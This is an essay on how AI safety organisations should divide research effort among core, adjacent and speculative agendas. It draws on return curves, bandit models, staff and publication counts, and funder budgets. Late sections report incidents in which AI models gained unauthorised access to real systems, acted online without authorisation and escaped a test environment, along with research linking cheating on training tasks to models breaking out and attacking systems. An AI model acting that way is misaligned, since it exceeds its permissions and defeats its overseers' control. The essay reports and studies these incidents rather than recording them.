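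The case for logarithmic returns comes mainly from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who set it out in a 2014 series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considered a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly related to their value. Suppose ten problems take 1 unit of resources each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten with 10 units, the next ten with 100 and the last ten with 1,000. Each batch takes ten times the resources of the one before and brings the same benefit, so the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used.

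Cotton-Barratt also worked through the case where researchers know nothing about the problems and put equal effort into all of them at once. In a field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of its value after 200. Logarithmic returns would have made it a fifth. The match was worse towards the end of the field, where doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. He thought this was probably because the model has a fixed list of problems, while research in most real fields seems to raise new questions.

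His reasoning does not apply to fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and people pursue many speculative agendas in the hope of such a discovery. He suggests treating such an agenda as a single problem of unknown difficulty. If the difficulty could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving the problem, so the expected return is still roughly logarithmic, although the actual return will be all or nothing.

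The history of science provides some evidence for logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt grants that this may have other causes. He also cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Cotton-Barratt points out that counting contributors is an indirect way to measure progress, but the difference between mature and young fields matters here because speculative agendas tend to be young.

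### Other curves

With square-root returns, an agenda that gets four times the effort yields twice as much. One more unit of effort on an agenda with weight *w* and effort *x* yields *w*/(2√*x*). The best split makes this yield equal across agendas, so each share is proportional to the square of the agenda's weight. Weights of 7:2:1 become 49:4:1, and the best split is about 91-7-2. When returns diminish more slowly, the agenda with the highest weight gets a larger share, because it takes longer to run out of good uses for the effort.

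Both curves belong to one family, in which each doubling of spending reduces the value of the next unit by the same proportion. The forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that returns follow such a curve if the cost-effectiveness of the available opportunities follows a power law, with a few excellent ones and many poor ones, and people take the best first. The post also reports that Open Philanthropy has used two curves from this family. In 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities, as diminishing even more slowly than under a square root curve. It later wrote that it tends to assume logarithmic returns for grantmaking by default.

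| Curve | Value of the next unit after spending doubles | Split for weights 7:2:1 | Split if the speculative weight triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's for GiveWell | 77% of before | 96-3-1 | 88-3-9 |
| Square root | 71% | 91-7-2 | 79-6-15 |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 70-20-10 | 58-17-25 |
| Steeper than logarithmic | 25% | 52-28-20 | 46-24-30 |

The illustrative weights are the same throughout, yet the best speculative share ranges from 1 to 30 percent. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he still leaned towards his own assumptions about how hard it is to find important breakthroughs. He thought a power law might suit a funder better, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, especially once a funder advertises that it is willing to pay.

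If Wagner-Döbler is right, returns from different agendas in one organisation may follow different curves. Suppose core and adjacent work have logarithmic returns and speculative work has square-root returns, scaled so that 70-20-10 is the best split of 100 units. The best speculative share is then 17 percent at 200 units and 42 percent at 1,000, because good opportunities run out sooner in core and adjacent work. A constant ratio suits a growing organisation only if the return curves for all its classes of work have the same shape.

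All four curves in the table are also infinitely steep at zero, so on any of them the first few hours spent on an agenda are extremely valuable, and every agenda with some chance of success should get at least a small share of the budget. This result is an artefact of the formulas. Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithm breaks down at the very start of a field, and an agenda with no staff is at that stage.

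A new agenda may instead need a minimum team before it yields anything. The AI Impacts wiki describes a framework in which an organisation's returns rise with its size up to some threshold and fall after it. Suppose a speculative agenda yields nothing with fewer than 15 people, and a group of 100 has core and adjacent weights of 7 and 2 with logarithmic returns. Moving 10 people to the agenda reduces the value of the core and adjacent work by 0.95 units and produces nothing in return. Moving 15 reduces it by 1.46, nearly a quarter of what the group would gain by doubling its core and adjacent staff. If the agenda is worth more than 1.46, it should get at least 15 people, and otherwise it should get none, so the conventional 10 percent is the wrong share in both cases.

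Nobody knows the minimum team size in advance, so a team's expected value rises gradually with its size instead of jumping at a known threshold. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) makes a similar point about maximums. A charity may be unable to use money beyond some hard limit, but if donors don't know where the limit is, the expected value of their money falls gradually. If the minimum team size is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 25 people, a team of 10 has a 25 percent chance of being large enough and a team of 20 has a 75 percent chance. Doubling the staff triples the chance, so the director still has reason to pick one such agenda and staff it properly instead of giving two agendas five people each.

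### What others already spend

The calculation so far treats an organisation as if it worked alone. But a safety organisation cares about the outcome for the world, and other groups are working on the same problems. Returns on an agenda diminish with the total effort on it, whoever supplies it, so the marginal returns to equalise are those calculated from the whole field's effort.

Suppose other organisations already spend 320 units on core work, 60 on adjacent work and 20 on speculative work, and one organisation adds 100. With weights of 7:2:1 and logarithmic returns, the best division of the combined 500 units is 350, 100 and 50. The organisation should therefore spend 30 on core work, 40 on adjacent work and 30 on speculative work.

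| | Core | Adjacent | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others spend | 320 | 60 | 20 |
| Best total for the field | 350 | 100 | 50 |
| The organisation should add | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Field total if it copies 70-20-10 | 390 | 80 | 30 |

If the organisation instead applied 70-20-10 to its own budget, the last unit spent on speculative work across the field would yield nearly twice as much as the last unit spent on core work. Its 100 units would add about 8 percent more value if it split them 30-40-30.

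The smaller an organisation is, the more lopsided its best split. With only 10 units to add, it should spend all of them on speculative work, whose marginal return starts highest and doesn't fall to that of adjacent work until the field total reaches 30. It should add nothing to core work until its budget passes about 57 units. The field's ratio is therefore a poor guide to the ratio any one member should adopt, and two organisations that agree on the weights could rightly run very different programmes.

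This depends on what the others do next. If another funder responds to the new speculative programme by moving 30 units of its own back to core work, the organisation has in effect funded core work. If several organisations notice the same shortage at once and all fill it, the field overshoots. The Centre for Effective Altruism suggests stating gaps in plain numbers so that people can coordinate without a calculation. This misrepresents the curve slightly, because returns continue after the gap is filled, but "adjacent work is short by 40 and speculative work by 30" is easier to act on than a pair of logarithms.

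An organisation may also be unusually good at one kind of work. If its core researchers achieve twice as much per unit as everyone else's, it should do more core work than the subtraction suggests and leave others to fill more of the shortage.

### Working to a deadline

The value of a speculative project often comes from a method that improves later work, and the method is worth more the longer people can use it. Suppose a project takes 10 units of effort and has a 10 percent chance of finding a method worth 20 extra units a year. The expected gain is 2 units a year, so the project breaks even after five years of use. If the project takes a year to run, it is worth starting only when the deadline is at least six years away.

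For a safety organisation, the deadline might be the arrival of AI systems too powerful for today's safety methods, and nobody knows when that will be. The gain in this example is proportional to the years of use, so only the average matters. If a successful method is equally likely to get two or ten years of use, the average is six years and the expected gain is 12, so the probe is worth its cost. It would lose money with two years of use and make it back with ten. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that planners should take this kind of uncertainty seriously, and that doing so matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for one person's contribution.

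The pace of work may also change before the deadline. If AI systems speed up research so that later work runs three times as fast, the method adds 60 units a year instead of 20, the expected gain is 6 units a year, and the probe needs only about 20 months of use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how an AI company divides its computing among research, safety and customers, uses a "research clock" that counts accumulated research capacity instead of months. On such a clock, the probe always needs the equivalent of five years of research at today's pace, though faster research completes that in less calendar time.

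Faster work can also reduce the probe's advantage. If researchers with better tools would find the same method themselves a year into the fast period, the probe is useful only until then. If the fast period starts at once, that gives one year of use, worth 6 units, which is less than the 10 units the probe requires.

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gave reasons for leaving much research until later. Distant threats are hard to foresee, so early work may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, and someone else might have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. But he thought work that changes a field's direction, improves people's skills or recruits more of them is more valuable when done early, and might be worth ten times as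 much. He also suggested, more tentatively, that some research should start early because each step depends on the last, and extra staff at the end can't make up for lost years.

When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk he had in mind. His argument for waiting depends on that long gap. If only a few years remain, waiting brings less hindsight, and a chain of steps that takes five years has to start now to finish in time. Early work on growth has had at least one success. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each. Coefficient Giving chose the example to illustrate how early bets compound, so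 it isn't good evidence of how early bets usually turn out.

Early safety research has a further advantage if its results last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how a regulator might limit both danger and delay. In its model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less hazardous, so earlier research protects more models. But later research may be more productive, and its knowledge has less time to go out of date. The balance depends on how productive safety research is, and the regulator has to write the rules before finding out. A director choosing a speculative share has much the same problem.

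### Learning while the work goes on

The probe was a single bet, but a research group can adjust after seeing early results. Mathematicians study this as the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must choose which to play, learning about each only by playing it.

One strategy is to score each machine by its estimated payout plus a bonus for uncertainty, and always play the one with the highest score. The bonus represents what the gambler could gain from learning more, so it depends on how many rounds remain. Lattimore (2015) calculated limits on it in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*. If the gambler's uncertainty about a machine has a standard deviation of 1, the bonus under his formula is at most about 2.2 with 100 rounds left and 1.5 with 10 left. In the last round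 it is zero, because the gambler has no later round in which to use what they learn. An organisation with a known deadline should also explore less as the deadline approaches, as in Chao and Kavadias's model.

A simpler plan is to explore for a while and then commit. A company with two website designs might show each to half its visitors for a week and then keep the winner. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that over long periods the best plan of this kind falls short of always using the better design by twice as much as the best plan that keeps adjusting. This is because later results sometimes contradict the early ones, and a company that has committed can't respond.

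Their formulas can also be applied to a permanent ratio. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 unit a round, the random variation in each result is also 1, and there are 1,000 rounds. Continuous adjustment loses about 14 units, and exploring then committing loses about 28. A rule that permanently gives the worse option a tenth of the rounds loses 100. That loss is justified only if the options keep changing. The review *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* notes that uncertainty is high for new options and for options that may have changed and have not been tried for some time, and that sampling them is valuable if enough time remains. A permanent speculative share therefore makes sense for a stream of new ideas but is hard to defend for one old idea that keeps giving poor results.

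In these models every play gives an immediate result, but speculative agendas don't. A second group of models comes closer to speculative research, because the options in them improve with practice. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) lists the choice of a research area among the problems these models fit. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, give an example with two options. Both improve at the same rate, so nobody can tell them apart, until half the available time has gone into them. Then one stops improving while the other continues.

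If there are 100 units of time and the better option reaches a yield of 1 per unit at the end, working only on the better option earns 50 in total and working only on the worse one earns 37.5. Splitting the time evenly earns 25, because neither option gets past the halfway point. Picking one at random and staying with it therefore beats diversifying, even if it turns out to be the worse one. Diversifying was better in the logarithmic case because each extra unit of time yielded less than the one before, while here practice makes each unit yield at least as much. Whether a director should spread speculative effort or concentrate it depends partly on whether an agenda yields less as people work on it or more as they build up skill. New agendas are probably closer to the second case, though I know of no measurement that would settle it.

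Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025) show in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* that the choice becomes harder with many options. With 25 agendas and no knowledge of which will keep improving, the best possible strategy can guarantee only about a fifth of what the best agenda would have produced, ignoring constant factors. If every agenda reaches at least half its final yield a quarter of the way through, the guarantee rises to about a third. Their strategy picks an agenda at random and drops it for good if its yield falls below a rising threshold. This rule is sensible for an agenda whose progress can be tested early, but it would wrongly drop one that produces results only at the end.

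Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends*, studied that harder kind. One option yields a reward of 1 a year. The other yields nothing until someone has put in an unknown number of years, and then its yearly reward rises by *a* each year. They proved that alternating never helps, so the best plan is to try the ambitious option first and, if it hasn't yielded anything by some date, switch permanently to the safe one. With *T* years available, a person should switch after *T* − √(2*T*/*a*) years to keep the worst-case shortfall as small as possible. For ten years and *a* = 1, that is about five and a half years.

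A group that gives the ambitious option 10 percent of its effort for ten years has put in the equivalent of one year of its full effort. If the option needs three such years, the group gets nothing from it. The model has only two options and no diminishing returns on the safe one, so it makes putting all effort into one option look better than it is.

Optimism also affects the result. Someone who expects the payoff to rise by 4 a year, when it will really rise by 1, persists for almost eight years. The extra persistence helps if the payoff would have begun between about five and a half and seven years in. If it would have begun later or never, the optimist ends up with less than the realist, in the worst case about 2.2 units instead of 4.5.

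### Agendas that fail together

So far, each agenda has been weighted separately, but several agendas often aim at the same result, and once one has succeeded the others add little. The second agenda is then worth the value of the result times the chance that the second succeeds and the first fails.

Suppose core work has a 60 percent chance of solving a problem and a speculative agenda has a 5 percent chance. If the speculative agenda can succeed only where core work does too, perhaps because it relies on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, it adds nothing to the overall chance of success. If the two are independent, it adds 5 percent of the remaining 40, or 2 percentage points. If it would work only where core work fails, it adds the full 5 points. The speculative agenda can therefore deserve two and a half times the weight it would have if the two were independent. With the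 illustrative weights of 7:2:1, that would change the best logarithmic split from 70-20-10 to about 61-17-22.

The right share also depends on how much the speculative agendas overlap. Ten independent agendas with a 5 percent chance each have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being true, and each has an even chance of working if it is. Each agenda still has a 5 percent chance, but the chance of at least one success falls to 10 percent, and the last nine agendas together add only 5 points. A director who spreads a speculative budget over ten such projects gets much less variety than ten independent projects would provide, and the percentage allocated to speculative work doesn't measure this difference.

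Coefficient Giving says it diversifies its AI giving and supports work that seems good across many possible futures. This is a reasonable response to overlap, provided the projects it funds depend on different assumptions about the future.

### When the estimates are wrong

All these calculations depend on weights that nobody can measure. Logarithmic returns make this less serious in one respect, because the director needs only the average of her possible weights. If she thinks the speculative weight is equally likely to be 1 or 3, she should use 2, which gives 64-18-18. The average can be much higher than the most likely value. A 90 percent chance of a weight of 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of 10 average to about 1.1, so it can still be right to give 10 percent to an agenda that is probably almost worthless.

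Choosing the wrong split does less harm than the range of possible answers suggests. Suppose the director spends 70-20-10 and the true speculative weight is not 1. The last column below gives the loss as the part of her budget she could have given up and still done equally well by dividing the rest correctly.

| True speculative weight | Best speculative share | Loss from spending 10% |
|---|---|---|
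| 0.1 | 1% | 7% of the budget |
| 0.33 | 4% | 3% |
| 1 | 10% | none |
| 3 | 25% | 9% |
| 10 | 53% | 43% |

Spending too little on a good agenda loses more value than spending too much on a poor one, which is a reason to err on the high side. But this depends on returns being logarithmic. With square-root returns, 10 percent is already generous, and the loss is about 11 percent when the true weight is a third and 4 percent when it is 3.

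By the same measure, a director who spends 70-20-10 when returns follow a square root loses about 7 percent of her budget, while one who spends 91-7-2 when returns are logarithmic loses 17 percent. A director who thinks the two curves are equally likely therefore risks less by choosing 70-20-10.

These losses also limit how much effort the calculation deserves. The director who can't decide between weights of 1 and 3, and splits her budget 64-18-18 as a compromise, loses between 1 and 3 percent of it whichever weight is right. A study that settled the question would be worth about 2 percent of her budget, so she shouldn't pay more than that for it.

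## How do AI safety organisations divide their research now?

The best split for one organisation depends on what the rest of the field already does. The large AI companies, the research institutes and the main funders describe their aims and topics, and some give total budgets, but none publishes its shares of dependable and speculative research. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge came closest, but it covered only one team's computing power. Outsiders have to estimate the shares by counting people or publications. Their counts from 2025 put speculative work between 2 and 25 percent, depending on what they counted and how they defined "speculative".

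### What the AI companies publish

The closest thing to a stated portfolio is *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company wanted its research to cover scenarios ranging from making AI safe being easy to it being extremely difficult. It was most excited about four directions: helping people supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check, working out how models compute their answers (mechanistic interpretability), training systems to follow good procedures and not only to get good results, and studying how systems learn and generalise. Anthropic did not estimate how likely each scenario was or say what share of its research each direction would receive.

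Spreading research over scenarios is harder than spreading it over projects, because what helps in one scenario can do harm in another. Suppose a company trains a more powerful model partly to study its faults. The model provides useful data at little risk if safety is easy, but if safety is extremely difficult, training it is dangerous and leaves less time for the research that scenario requires. Giving 10 percent of the research budget to the difficult scenario wouldn't make up for the danger and the lost time. A company's research shares therefore describe only part of how it has hedged.

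Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now groups the company's public goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Security means preventing the theft or sabotage of its models, safeguards prevent people from using them dangerously, and alignment means ensuring that the models don't cause harm on their own initiative. These headings sort work by the kind of danger, while the 2023 plan sorted it by how hard the problem might be. They don't show how much work Anthropic intends for the case where the problem is extremely difficult. Anthropic's research pages describe an alignment team that trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and tests models under a broad range of circumstances. Researchers can do all of this on current models. Anthropic may still support many long shots, since a company is more likely to publish goals for work it can promise to deliver.

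OpenAI is only slightly more specific. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models. "Much" could mean 40 percent or 90 percent. It argued that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, which independent researchers often can't get. It announced the policy alongside a contribution to the Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers.

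This division of labour makes a company's staff list a poor guide to the research it supports. If a company employs 100 safety researchers, all working on current models, and funds ten outsiders to work on theory, theorists make up none of its safety staff but 9 percent of the safety researchers it funds. The arrangement suits speculative research poorly when the work needs a lot of computing, because the outsiders don't have the computers and the company's own researchers are busy with current models.

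### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Google DeepMind doesn't publish a split either, but its interpretability team has explained a change of direction in detail. In late 2025 the team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering, which tries to reconstruct the computation inside a model, to concrete safety problems that it could work on with today's models.

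In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), the team's leader, supported the change with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there had studied whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. Activation steering, a simple method that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than complex methods. Nanda concluded that interpretability teams should test their work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal. A proxy task might be to find a flaw that colleagues have deliberately hidden in a model.

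Nanda's team still allows exploration, but recommends fixing its length in advance because researchers who follow their curiosity can get lost in details. A focused project starts from a proxy task and tries the simplest methods first. An exploratory project starts from curiosity and must eventually show results on a proxy task. The time limit applies to each exploration and doesn't set the share of the team that may explore. In the group of 100, the ten explorers could follow the rule by starting a new three-month exploration every quarter. The speculative share would stay at 10 percent, but an agenda that needs three years before its first result would never finish.

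A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers can almost never explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Both examples are successes, so they can't show how often curiosity-driven research fails. A proxy task also demands less than he implies, because a team only has to show that its method does something measurable, not predict its effect on the world. His objection is stronger against the time limit, since a theory may have nothing to measure for years.

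Nanda changed course because he lowered his estimate of the odds of success. Introducing an interview with him, the podcaster Wiblin reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team still works on interpretability, so a census that sorted people by field would not show its move from a long shot to work much more likely to succeed.

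### Organisations with a single agenda

Many independent organisations pursue one agenda, so they have little research to divide. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 31 full-time staff working on evaluations at METR, which tests AI systems, and 19 at Apollo Research. Redwood Research has ten people on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems without trusting them. The Alignment Research Center has four on theory, and reserving 70 percent of so small a team for core work would make no sense. The balance of research across such organisations depends on which of them funders support.

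Some non-profits cover several areas. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces funding commitments that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, obtained in 2025. The total pays for both research and efforts to bring more people into the field, so readers can't tell from it how FAR.AI divides its research.

The UK AI Security Institute keeps its own research separate from its grants. The growth analysis counts 50 technical staff there and puts them all under evaluations. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from a coalition that includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute has since announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, which brings the total to £27 million. The project works like a strategic bucket, because alignment proposals don't have to compete with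 the testing of new models. Risky alignment proposals must still compete with safer ones, however, and the institute hasn't published how it divides the money between them.

### A census sorted two ways

Two counts from 2025 allow a rough estimate for the whole field. The growth analysis counts people. Its author found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated each one's staff from its website. The rows for active technical organisations add up to 624 people, four more than the author's stated total. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and with 40, and counting it once at the higher figure leaves 614.

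*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, lists publications from the year to November 2025 under 74 agendas. It has 772 entries, though some publications appear more than once. Both counts predate the incidents of summer 2026.

Neither count has a "speculative" category, so the shares depend on a judgement about each agenda. One method is to sort agendas by their chance of success. Work is core if its methods already succeed at least partly on current models, adjacent if they have worked in experiments but might fail on the full problem, and speculative if nobody has shown that the central idea can work. Another method is to sort by how soon the results could be used. Work is then core if a company could apply the results to its current models, adjacent if the results need a few more years, and speculative if they depend on a theory or a kind of AI system that doesn't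 exist yet.

| Kind of work | Publications | By chance of success | By time to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing current models, training them and guarding against misuse | 366 | core | core |
| AI control, and monitoring models' written reasoning | 39 | adjacent | core |
| Interpretability tools for particular jobs, such as detecting lies | 89 | adjacent | core |
| Using AI systems to supervise other AI systems | 25 | adjacent | adjacent |
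| Problems involving many AI systems or conflicting human values | 62 | adjacent | adjacent |
| Interpretability that aims at a full understanding of models | 113 | speculative | adjacent |
| Theory, and systems designed to be safe from the start | 78 | speculative | speculative |

The split depends most on how one classifies interpretability research that aims at full understanding. It is speculative when classified by chance of success, at least if Nanda is right about the odds, but adjacent when classified by time to use, because researchers can use partial results long before they understand a whole model. Moving it from speculative to adjacent lowers the speculative share of publications from 25 percent to 10 percent.

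| What is counted, and how | Core | Adjacent | Speculative | Impossible to sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, by chance of success | 47% | 28% | 25% | none |
| Publications, by time to use | 64% | 26% | 10% | none |
| People, by chance of success | 39% | 15% | 13% | 33% |
| People, by time to use | 50% | 15% | 2% | 33% |

The growth analysis has a single category for interpretability, with 122 people, so the rows for people also assume that these researchers divide between tools and full understanding in the same proportion as the publications. The analysis gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. A third of the field falls under "miscellaneous", which the analysis describes as mostly empirical work, so most of those people probably belong in the core or adjacent classes.

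Sorted by time to use, the publications split 64-26-10, which resembles 70-20-10. Nobody planned this split, and a few different judgements would change it. The split by chance of success also depends on judgement. For example, sparse coding, a method that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, accounts for 44 of the 113 publications on full understanding. Counting it as a practical tool would lower the speculative share by chance of success from 25 percent to 19 percent.

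Publications also measure effort badly. The review's compilers estimate that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, the repeated adjustments companies make to models before release, but the two agendas with that name have 18 publications between them. The growth analysis counts only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, so it leaves out most of the 500. If the two groups barely overlap, adding 500 people to the 614 cuts the speculative share of people to about 7 percent when research is classified by chance of success and 1 percent when it is classified by time to use.

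Another error makes the speculative share look too small. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* was meant to include early work that is hard to describe, but by its own account it mostly captured problems on which someone can already write a paper. Each entry is based on only about two hours of work and on public information. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the review, reported that the titles of its three listed publications were invented, apparently by a language model. Three entries hardly affect a total of 772, but the reader wondered whether other sections had the same fault.

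A commenter on the growth analysis objected that it counts people at self-described AI safety organisations and misses many academics who do the same work, including those at Chinese institutes. The author agreed that the count was only a proxy for the field's size. Including these academics could shift the shares in either direction, because they may work on anything from testing current models to pure theory.

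The smallest agendas can depend on a single organisation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 18 people who have worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to have goals. Ten of them were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical research the paper marks as closed in 2024. The paper also lists the institute as a non-technical organisation, with five people doing advocacy. The three remaining agent foundations groups have five, two and one people. No organisation in the field had a rule requiring it to fill the gap.

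Such an agenda's share of staff can also shrink when nobody leaves. The number of technical safety staff grows by an estimated 21 percent a year, according to the analysis. If the agenda keeps its eight remaining people while the field grows at that rate, their share will halve in under four years.

### How funders treat speculative topics

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) showed its preferences more openly than most funders. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered about $40 million over five months, and possibly much more if it received enough good applications. It listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. Those three were "new moonshots" for aligning AI far more capable than people, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new designs for more transparent models. Open Philanthropy advised applicants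 who could work in other areas to avoid these three.

A high bar has the opposite effect to a floor, because it can turn away a moonshot that would have won a grant under the usual standard. But a high bar can make sense if the funder can't judge moonshots well. Suppose the average proposal is worth 5 and the funder wants only those worth at least 7. If 80 percent of a proposal's apparent advantage over the average is usually real, the funder should require a score of 7.5. If only 40 percent is real, it should require a score of 10. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew, which fits this explanation, though it didn't give this as the reason for the daggers. A funder that rarely supports moonshots also has few chances to learn how to judge them.

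Open Philanthropy did want research for the distant future. One of its two stated motivations was to find safety techniques that would still work on AI far beyond human level, and it was far from confident that any existing technique would. It starred one such area, which uses a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of very rare misbehaviour. This is difficult, but researchers can check their estimates on models small enough to test directly. The star and the daggers therefore seem to depend more on how easily someone can evaluate the work than on when it will be useful.

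Open Philanthropy also rewarded novelty within ordinary areas. Its detailed criteria, *TAIS RFP Research Areas*, favoured new ways of finding what a model represents internally over small improvements to existing ones. Proposals to make models reason more in plain language had to go beyond what companies already had a commercial reason to do. This follows the same logic as subtracting what others spend before choosing a split.

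Typical projects under the call were to last six months to two years, though Open Philanthropy also offered general support to organisations. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants of two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to over $5 million, for projects of one to three years. It announces no reserve for high-risk work. In the example based on Chao and Kavadias's model, the radical programme was still behind after three years and ahead after five. Researchers can apply for a second grant, but they have to show results at about the time when a slow agenda has none.

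Funders' budgets are growing so fast that a fixed ratio would be hard to meet. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, a philanthropic adviser, directed over $60 million in 2025. A running total on Longview's website then rose from $89 million to $266 million by June 2026, and doubling that increase gives about $354 million for the year. Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, plans to donate $100 million in 2026. If all of Longview's money went to AI safety and 10 percent were reserved for speculative work, the reserve would have grown from $6 million to about $35 million in a year, enough to employ about 175 people at $200,000 each. The growth analysis lists 14 people in the categories that count as speculative by time to use. The money could attract newcomers from mathematics or philosophy, but probably not 160 good ones in a year.

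### Effort moved in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking a cybersecurity test run by an outside organisation, and a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment.

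The best-documented transfer of staff came before these incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April because its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers and its staff were using many more autonomous AI agents. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from model training teams to safeguards and security. Most teams had finished by early summer.

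The 150 engineers were almost four times as many people as the growth analysis counts at Anthropic. They don't belong in the same total because they were securing computer systems, not doing safety research, but they show how quickly a company can move people to urgent work when its leaders decide to.

Anthropic set strict criteria for each team to meet before its members went back to their old jobs, rather than using a ratio to decide how long the transfer would last. This addresses a weakness of the loans that wear down a reserved share, because nobody specifies when people borrowed that way will return. An explorer could be lent to a core team on the same terms, although a team that finds the help useful has a reason to decide that it hasn't met the criteria.

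The company also shifted effort within its training work. Models learn partly by practising tasks that automatically reward success, and they can solve some of these tasks by cheating. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and asked their builders to test and repair them. It flagged problems in over 10 percent of the tasks. After the incidents, it paused the riskier training tasks for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until the testers adopted new precautions.

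As part of its response, Anthropic researched the causes of the incidents by deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulated security tests, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Anthropic concluded that substantial cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm to complete a task, though it doesn't believe cheating was the only cause of the incidents. The result is useful immediately, so this is core work if research is classified by time to use, even though the company couldn't have known in advance what the experiment would find.

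Outsiders can't tell whether speculative research lost people in these changes. Anthropic wrote that the April effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary, but it didn't say which research or how many researchers were affected. The researchers it mentions came from training new models, so safety work as a whole may have gained staff while particular safety agendas lost some.

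Coefficient Giving writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it wants to help its grantees expand while still making progress on neglected priorities that take a long time, but it gives no figure for either. One of its examples is Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped carry out an independent investigation of an incident. In an organisation of about ten people, a few weeks of the chief scientist's time is a large part of the time available for new ideas, and that time wouldn't appear in a census that listed all ten under AI control.

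## What share should a safety organisation give to speculative agendas?

A company eventually learns from the market which of its investments paid off, but a safety organisation has no comparable test. If it trains a model not to deceive its operators and then finds no deception, the training may have worked, the model may never have been inclined to deceive, or it may be deceiving people without being caught. A director of safety research therefore couldn't calculate her own version of Nagji and Tuff's 10-20-70 figures, even in hindsight, and has to choose a share based on arguments about the problem.

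Levinthal and March thought organisations explore too little partly because others copy their discoveries. A safety organisation wants others to copy its methods, so it has more reason to explore than a company in the same position.

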